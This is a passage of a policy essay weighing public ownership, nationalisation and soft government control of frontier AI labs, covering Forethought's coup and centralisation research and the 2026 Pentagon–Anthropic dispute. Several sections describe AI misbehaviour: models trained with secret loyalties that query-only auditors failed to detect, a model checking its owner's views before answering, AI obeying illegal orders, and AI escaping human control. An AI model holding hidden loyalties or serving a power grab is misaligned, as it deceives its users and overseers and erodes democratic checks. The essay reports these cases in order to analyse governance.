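Some proposals would put the public in charge of AI development itself. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the labs may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, and free models from Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind. Under their proposal, the government would take over the companies only if investors gave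 up on them, and would then split each in two.

One half would develop models, much as America's national laboratories research nuclear physics. The other would run the data centres like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The public labs would publish their work, train only on properly licensed data and refuse advertising. They would also stop trying to build AGI and concentrate on useful products. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

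Investors have not given up so far, as Anthropic's stock market debut in November showed. If the labs did fail, the government could probably buy their equipment cheaply, but running it would still be expensive. For the twelve months after September 2026, Anthropic alone owes payments equal to more than a third of the $200 billion Congress spends on all research and development.

Keeping staff would be another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders would set salaries at civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. That might work after a crash, when few private labs could offer more. If Google or a foreign lab were still hiring, the public agencies could lose the people who made the companies worth rescuing. If free models really are nearly as good, the government might do better to build a public lab around one of them than to take over OpenAI.

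Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, has proposed a commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over America's nuclear programme from the army in 1947. The AEC owned the country's nuclear material and most of the plants that made it, while private contractors ran many of those plants. An AI commission built the same way could own the largest data centres and the model weights, and hire companies to do the work. The government could set it up without waiting for a market crash, as Schneier and Sanders's plan would require.

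The table compares how much money and how much control each plan would transfer.

| Plan | What the public would get | Who would direct the companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanders bill** | Half the shares, and a yearly payout if Congress approves it | Existing managers, with a public commission holding half the votes |
| **OpenAI's offer** | 5% of the shares of each lab that joins | Probably existing managers, but the voting rights are undecided |
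| **Intel stake** | About 10% of the shares, held by the government | Existing managers |
| **Anthropic's digital dividend** | Payments funded by a tax on the AI sector | Existing managers |
| **Schneier and Sanders** | Ownership of the failed labs and their data centres | Public agencies that answer to Congress |

Only the first and last would clearly give the public a say over which models the labs build. A tax could satisfy someone mainly worried about lost wages, but a non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI would do very little for someone who distrusts the labs' judgement.

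### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. Officials decide when the labs may release models, which chips they may export and how quickly new data centres can connect to the grid. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government with a stake becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on the public interest. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* suggests that such a government might connect AI data centres to the grid faster and spread the cost over other electricity customers.

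The larger the government's stake, the stronger its incentive to protect AI valuations. Under the Sanders bill, a safety rule that lowered AI valuations by 10% would cut the annual payout by $35 billion, or about $100 per person, which politicians would notice before an election. The same fall would reduce the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI by about $4 billion. That is small next to the federal budget, though it might still affect how officials treated OpenAI's rivals.

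Supporters can reply that ownership would enlarge an existing conflict of interest, since every government already profits from the companies it regulates. The US federal corporate tax takes 21% of their profits, and Anthropic's digital dividend would also depend on a thriving AI sector. But a tax applies to all companies alike, while a stake in one lab gives the government a reason to favour that lab. OpenAI's proposal that every leading lab contribute would reduce favouritism among them, though the government would still have a reason to protect the group from newcomers and free models.

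Shares without votes may be the worst arrangement in this respect, because the government would profit from a risky launch but could not vote against it. The Sanders bill tries to address this by making public safety one of the commission's goals and freeing its directors from the duty to put profit first. The commission would also be separate from the agencies that regulate AI. However, Congress would both write the AI laws and spend the payout.

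A public agency can face the same conflict even without shareholders. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to think that promotion was weakening regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that modelled an AI agency on the AEC would be wise to separate the two jobs from the start.

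Officials may also have a personal financial stake. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage the trust that holds the assets. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependants from owning shares in the AI companies it covers, but would not restrict the president who nominates them or the members of Congress who draw up the lists.

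## The case that government control would concentrate power

Aschenbrenner and Sanders want very different things from the state, but both expect it to control AI more safely than a private company would. Critics doubt this because a government already has an army, a police force and the power to make law. They argue that if it also controlled the most capable AI, the people and institutions that now restrain it would be much less able to do so.

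Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the argument carefully in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They examine what would change if all the AGI projects in the United States and allied countries merged into one. Because they focus on centralisation rather than ownership, their reasoning applies fully to a single government project but only partly to a state that buys shares in several competing labs.

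### What would change if the labs merged

A merged project would have no domestic rivals and more compute, staff and money than any one lab has now. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. At present, an engineer at Anthropic can test OpenAI's claims about a new model, and Anthropic may gain customers if the claims are false. Competition also gives labs a reason to assure customers that a model serves its users and not its developer, an assurance that a monopoly could drop without losing business.

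Everyone outside the project would probably get worse AI. Competition forces companies to release better models sooner and sell them to more people at lower prices, and a single project would face little of that pressure. Hadshar and Davidson are less concerned about chatbots than about future systems that could greatly increase what a person or an organisation can do. If officials had such systems while newspapers, opposition parties and state governments had only older ones, the institutions meant to check the government would fall steadily behind it.

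By June 2026, American officials had begun deciding who could use some new models. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). "It's hard to build when there's a moving target," said Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their complaint was commercial, but an official who can choose which companies get a model could also reward friendly companies and punish critical ones.

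The project and the presidency would also work more closely together. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work with the US government, but the president and senior officials have limited time, so they can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them. A single project would gain access to public money and other government resources, and would find it harder to refuse the government's requests.

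The Sanders bill would avoid much of this, because the labs would keep competing and selling to the public. But it would give half the votes at every large lab to one commission, whose members the president nominates.

A single project could try to recreate the competition it had eliminated, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such arrangements would be as reliable as competition between labs. A private lab sells access to its models because it would otherwise lose out to competitors, while a government project would do so under a policy that the government could change.

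Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", because it could concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this and call their work a rough research note. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Their guess could be wrong if they have misjudged how a merger would affect racing and security, or if someone designs a single project with much stronger checks than any they have seen.

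Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of dictatorship by five percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the merger lowers it by only two points, less than the five it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If it starts at 50%, the merger lowers it by ten points, which outweighs the added five. Someone very worried about losing control of AI could therefore accept everything Forethought says about power and still want a merger, provided it made AI safer, though Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would help much.

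They also point out that a government able to run a single project well would probably regulate several labs well too. They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, but abusing a monopoly would be worse than regulating several labs incompetently, because a monopoly leaves much less expertise and computing power outside the government's control.

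### Why a coup could need fewer people

Concentrated power does not have to end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the usual means of correction fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar offered such an explanation in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*.

The coup report starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people, as the leaders of the Kapp Putsch discovered when Berlin's civil servants refused to work for them. Some AI companies share the concern that AI could weaken this dependence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the phrase "many hands" for the people a power grab has always needed. The coup report identifies three conditions that would make it easier for a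 small group to take power without their help.

A few people might be able to use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could then plan, gather intelligence and develop technology faster than the institutions that might resist them. In a market with several strong labs, a group would struggle to keep that advantage because a competitor would soon sell a similar model. A single government project would have no competitors, so the people running it could keep its best model to themselves for as long as they liked.

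**AI that is loyal to office-holders.** Governments might replace staff with AI systems trained to obey whoever runs the organisation. This would require no tampering or secrecy. An American soldier swears an oath to the Constitution and has a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, while a civil servant can resign or talk to a journalist. An AI system trained only to follow the chain of command would carry out the illegal order. Even a well-meaning leader might prefer such a system, because one that questions its orders is less convenient.

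**Secret loyalties.** A secretly loyal model could serve a foreign state, a company executive or another powerful actor, according to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Because AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty might also pass from one model to the next.

These conditions are only partly in place. *AI Integrity*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that over 60% of US federal employees use AI every day. But much of that use is research and drafting, and employees who use AI to write memos can still refuse an order. The danger grows as agencies let AI systems act for them and cut the staff who used to do the work.

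Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI, so the evidence for this argument comes from history, reasoning and laboratory experiments. The experiments are strongest on whether someone could hide a loyalty in a model. According to the position paper, developers can already train models to have secret loyalties that auditors can't detect if they can only question the model.

The paper also mentions a widely used model that checked one person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users found searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. They noticed because xAI had released the model to the public and it displayed some of its reasoning. If a government had kept the model for its own officials, the public would have had no chance to find out.

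### Who would notice a hidden loyalty

Hadshar and Davidson care about the number of expert groups outside a project because each additional group makes a hidden loyalty more likely to be caught. Suppose that each group independently has a 30% chance of catching one. A single group would miss it 70% of the time, while the chance that four groups would all miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

This assumes that one group's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that half the time a shared problem, such as a weakness in their common testing methods or pressure from the same official, defeats all four groups. The other half of the time, each group has a 60% chance of success. Each group's overall chance of success is still 30%, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 51%. Adding more groups would barely help, because the shared problem would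 still defeat all of them half the time.

Auditors can miss a hidden goal in a model if they lack sufficient access to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not. One failure is thin evidence, but rival labs are in the same position as that team, since they can buy access to a competitor's model but cannot examine its weights or training data.

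Rival labs may therefore be worse at detecting secret loyalties than Forethought's argument suggests. They probably help more by giving engineers somewhere else to work. An engineer who resigns in protest from one of several labs can keep working on frontier AI at another. If there were only one project, resigning would mean leaving the field, so engineers would be much more reluctant to speak up.

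Another common cause is the president. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, including the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Security Agency. These bodies have good reason to look for a model's loyalty to a foreign power or a company's chief executive, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president they work for. An evaluator with deep access to a model could also change how it behaves.

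Private ownership gives some protection because the developer and the government inspector have different interests. The government wants to find any loyalty to the company's executives in its AI models, and the company could refuse an improper request from the White House, sue over it or leak it. If the president appointed both the lab's managers and its inspectors, neither group would have much reason to check the models for loyalty to the president.

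The protection is limited, because the executive branch already has considerable power over private labs. It grants export licences for the chips they need, enforces competition law and buys their products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. A lab that depends on officials may start doing what it thinks they want before they ask.

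### Cronyism, censorship and presidential pressure

Free-market critics expect nationalisation to cause harm well before anyone attempts a coup. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that under state ownership companies would compete to please the officials who hand out contracts and protection, rather than to make the best product. He cites reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that found political interference in state-owned companies and warned of politicians using these companies to reward allies.

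Thierer also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board protected the established airlines so much that the government should abolish it. His experience supports the worry that a government with shares in the leading labs would protect them from newcomers.

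Even a small stake can give officials a lot of influence. The Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Keeping a steel plant open mainly affects shareholders and one local economy, but Thierer fears that officials with similar rights over an AI company would interfere with its models' answers. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

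David Sacks makes a similar argument in harsher terms. He said nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He warned conservatives about a central government AI that would rewrite history, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Such a system would threaten whichever party was out of power.

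Sacks is right that AI could remove a practical limit on surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full time to watch about 16 million people, and relied on many more informers. Few states could afford to do the same. AI that can read messages and listen to calls would make surveillance on that scale much cheaper.

However, a government can buy such a system without owning a lab. After a dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to cut its use of the company's models, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Competition protects the public from surveillance only if every capable company refuses to take part.

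Several of the critics' best examples of abuse also involve private companies. Thierer accuses Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The Foundation for American Innovation recalls that officials in the Biden White House pressed social media platforms to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

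These cases show that presidents of both parties will pressure companies that control information, and that private ownership leaves those companies room to resist. A broadcaster can fight for its licence in court, and a platform can refuse to remove a post. The managers of a state-owned lab would find it harder to resist because the government would be their employer.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks the stakes Trump has discussed are already a form of pressure. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he mocks news reports that present them as a dividend for the public. He describes the stakes as the president's demand for a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The evidence for this reading is circumstantial, and Altman raised the idea of such stakes long before the president backed it in public. But a company that expects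 trouble may well make an offer before anyone demands one.

Supporters of public AI can be just as suspicious. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect to get more back in favourable policy. Companies could buy favours this way, or pay for protection as Masnick describes, whenever a president negotiates privately with each one. The Sanders bill is less open to this abuse than Trump's talks, because it would take the same percentage from every company it covers.

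### Private labs already concentrate power

Supporters of state control can fairly reply that a few companies already control frontier AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and at some labs ordinary shareholders can't remove the chief executive either.

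Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models far more powerful than the ones they have released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described a debate over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

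Anthropic had described one such model, "Model 2", in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called this a normal part of research, and the model was only modestly better than its best earlier one, but the company was still benefiting from a model that customers could not buy.

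This weakens an important part of Forethought's case. Hadshar and Davidson expect competition to push labs to sell their best systems, which would keep the rest of society from falling too far behind. But if labs decide that their strongest models are too dangerous to sell, or more valuable for building the next model, the public could fall nearly as far behind as it would under a single project. The labs could at least check one another, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have powerful internal models.

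A lab that withholds a model because it cannot control it may be acting responsibly. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down even when doing so is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. But outsiders can't easily check these explanations, and a company that wanted to hoard its best model could give the same ones.

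Concentrated private power might never lead to a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar describes a future in which elections still take place and voters grow richer. Voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. This could all happen without anyone breaking the law, so courts might have no grounds to intervene.

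Some labs try to limit their own power. Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If the training works, Claude joins the many people who could refuse to cooperate with a power grab. But Anthropic wrote the instruction and could remove it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the document containing the instruction makes the company's decision-making the final authority and ranks Anthropic above its customers. A government that nationalised Anthropic could rewrite that document.

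Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, objects to leaving so much to the goodwill of a few people. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many lab leaders are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He cites a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen its model's answers for people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but it bothers Konwinski that the company thought the decision was its to make.

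Konwinski is writing about private companies, but his principle applies equally to a government ministry. He wants a shared research centre, funded by public, charitable and company money, where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a closed lab. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers published protocols that anyone could build on. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that he is putting $100 million of his own money into the effort.

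That is a lot for one person to give, but Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. He admits that even a well-funded research centre could not match the largest labs' budgets. Such a centre could train independent experts and study the labs' models, which would help address the shortage of outside scrutiny. But the labs would still control the most powerful models, and open work at the frontier might give dangerous capabilities to more people.

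### When state control would be better or worse than company control

The two kinds of concentration differ in what the people in charge can do and in who can stop them. The table compares one of several private labs with a single project run by an elected government.

| | One of several private labs | A single state project |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can remove its leaders?** | Directors, shareholders, founders or a trust | Voters at the next election, or Congress by impeachment |
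| **What force does it command?** | None of its own | The army and the police |
| **Who can overrule it?** | Regulators, Congress and the courts | Congress and the courts, if the executive obeys them |
| **Where can unhappy staff and users go?** | To another lab | Abroad, or to weaker models |
| **Who can inspect its models?** | Government agencies, and auditors the lab admits | Agencies under the same president, unless Congress creates another inspector |

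Companies also start with much less power than governments. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, while the largest national economies earn many times that. A lab that wanted to rule a country would first have to overcome its government or win it over, whereas a president would already control the armed forces and might need only the AI to rule without limits.

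For this reason, one private lab among several competitors is probably less dangerous than a state monopoly. The comparison changes if one lab gets far ahead of the others. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that a lab that automates AI research could do this. They don't think ordinary market forces make a monopoly inevitable, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. But if a single private lab did win, its leaders would be unelected and no competitor could restrain them, so a government that still answered to voters and courts would be the better owner.

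Anthropic suggests judging any concentration of power by how someone gained it, whether anyone can hold them to account and whether they act openly. By those tests, state control looks best when a legislature has approved it in public, several labs survive, the opposition and the press can use good models, and the inspectors don't work for the president. It looks worst when a president takes over the labs by emergency order, merges them in secret and uses their models to replace the officials who might object. Whoever wins the next election will inherit the project, so it isn't enough to judge the current government.

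A government can take over a private lab later if the lab becomes too powerful, but taking AI back from a government that no longer needs its officials' cooperation would be much harder. This is a good reason to delay nationalisation, unless a lab might soon be strong enough to resist a takeover. To judge how soon that could happen, the government would need to know what the labs' unreleased models can do.

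## The view that governments will control AI companies without owning them

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argued that the US government was unlikely to take over the frontier labs because it could get the control it wanted without owning them. They expected soft nationalisation instead, in which officials would use one power after another as their security concerns grew.

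### Why Cheng and Katzke doubted a takeover

Cheng and Katzke, like Aschenbrenner, expect Washington to step in once AI starts to affect the military balance, but they disagree with him about how. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia about $3 trillion, so buying them would be extremely expensive. The big technology companies have also built their long-term plans around their AI labs, so taking the labs away would hurt shareholders and provoke a long fight in Congress and the courts. Since the 1980s, American policymakers have tended to trust private competition more than state management.

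Cheng and Katzke also think ownership would give the government little that it needs. Officials care most about hacking, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and they could impose controls in those areas while leaving the companies' ordinary commercial products alone.

The two researchers list thirteen sets of levers. Each set runs from ordinary regulation to much closer control.

| Lever | What the government would control |
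|---|---|
| **Oversight** | What officials know about a lab's daily work |
| **Management** | How the lab runs from day to day |
| **Joint projects** | Which research the lab does for the state |
| **Development limits** | How far the lab may take large-scale research |
| **Customer limits** | Who may use the models |
| **Limits on use** | What people may use the models for |
| **Compute limits** | How many chips the lab gets and what it does with them |
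| **Staff rules** | What key employees may disclose and where they may work next |
| **Research secrecy** | What the lab may publish |
| **Cybersecurity rules** | How the lab protects its weights and code |
| **Containment rules** | How the lab isolates or restricts a model already in use |
| **Shareholding** | Some of the company's shares, and perhaps votes |
| **Profit rules and special taxes** | How much of its profit the company keeps |

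An early critic thought Cheng and Katzke were treating AI too much like an ordinary industry. The critic argued that officials would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles if they became frightened enough of superintelligence. Cheng and Katzke replied that political concern would probably grow over two to five years, and that officials would try smaller measures first.

That seems plausible, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because a takeover in 2028 could count as the last step in the process. The forecast does rule out a government that leaves the labs alone, and it implies that a sudden jump from ordinary regulation to a state-run project is unlikely.

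### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious clash so far began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

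In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

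The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

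Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act would allow this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, pointed out that Hegseth only needed a threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour, not a win in court. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

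Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

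Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under one of the laws can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand.

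Lin also found that the designation violated the law it was based on. That law covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and it does not let the Pentagon bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

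In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority read that definition to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive.

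Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had enforced its terms openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between obeying the Pentagon and receiving the same label.

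The two courts applied different definitions, so their readings of the law do not directly conflict, but they disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Lin's account fits the government's actions better. A refused contract term is a reasonable explanation for a customer switching suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, or why his department kept negotiating with a company it had just called a security threat.

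The Pentagon still had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, a complaint that news reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander would not want to depend on such assurances during a battle.

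On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

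Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for this prediction. The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic may not get that work back even if it wins.

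### How the White House began to influence releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave only selected organisations access to a preview. By early May it wanted to expand the preview from about 50 companies to 120, and the White House objected. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials cited security and feared that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the larger group and government customers. Anthropic denied being short of compute.

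Mythos also led the administration to change its mind about testing models before release. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that asked labs to test their models and share the results. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models early. In Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, sources at the labs said they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. The June executive order, with its 30-day review, was also voluntary.

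On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government legally required the company to cut off all foreign citizens, including those on its own staff (John, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the same requests worked on weaker models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a filter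 to block attempts to write such code. So the government had got a private company to change its product in less than three weeks.

In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes the delay as a response to a government request. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. Lutnick's department had just forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously even if no law required him to wait.

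The table shows what each step rested on and where it stood in late 2026.

| Step | Basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on Anthropic across all agencies** (February) | Presidential order | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| **Designation under the narrower law** (March) | Law | Judge Lin has struck it down |
| **Designation under the 2018 law** (March) | Law | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
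| **Objection to wider Mythos access** (May) | Apparently a request | Newer models have overtaken it |
| **Early testing by the Commerce Department** (May) | Voluntary agreements | Presumably still in place |
| **30-day review before release** (June) | Request, set out in an executive order | Presumably still in place |
| **Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** (June) | Law | Lifted on 30 June |
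| **Delay of GPT-5.6** (June) | Request, with a reported warning | Over; OpenAI now sells newer models |

These events largely fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast. Two years after they wrote, officials had restricted who could use the models, delayed a release and arranged to test models, all without taking over a lab. Officials had not limited how much the labs could train, which matches another of the pair's predictions, that Washington would not slow AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same.

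But Cheng and Katzke expected control to increase step by step, and the events of 2026 were less orderly. The government went from negotiating with Anthropic to blacklisting it within days, and dropped the export controls in less than three weeks. In the spring, some officials were removing Anthropic's models from federal agencies while others were trying to bring Mythos in. None of the thirteen levers quite describes the harshest measure of the year, which was to stop buying from a company and tell others to stop too.

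### How often Washington has controlled major inventions

Forecasts of government control can also draw on history. One exploratory study estimated how often the US government had controlled important inventions, using a list of 27.5 cases from 1880 to 2023 compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways. The list includes the car, the laser, the electronic computer and the first synthetic virus.

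The study counts the government as controlling an invention if, just before the invention first succeeded, the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and using it. Joint projects with companies can qualify, but AI regulation at the time of the study would not. Some inventions get partial scores, such as the electronic computer, which counts as one-third government-controlled.

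By this measure the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 inventions, or 28%. The share was higher during the world wars and the Cold War (35%) than in other years (19%). It was also higher for inventions that cost more than about a billion dollars in today's money (38%) than for cheaper ones (24%). Frontier AI is very expensive, so the study suggests giving the costly inventions three times as much weight, which raises the overall figure to 31%.

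The 38% is based on only eight costly inventions, three of them government-controlled, so reclassifying one would change the figure to 25% or 50%. The study's list of inventions leaves out the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. It is also inconsistent about when an invention counts as complete, which matters because a scientific breakthrough can come years before a working product. The study presents its figures as rough guesses and warns that the 28% ignores everything particular to AI.

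The figures are also better evidence about a Manhattan Project than about soft nationalisation, in which the government would take control of established private companies. Government employees completed about six of the 7.7 inventions that the government controlled, and contractors completed fewer than two. The threshold of half the decisions misses partial control, because a government that could decide only which foreigners may use a model would count as having no control. By the study's definition, the US government probably did not control the labs in late 2026. It had intervened in some releases, but the companies still chose what to train, whom to hire and what to charge.

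### Whether control without ownership concentrates power less

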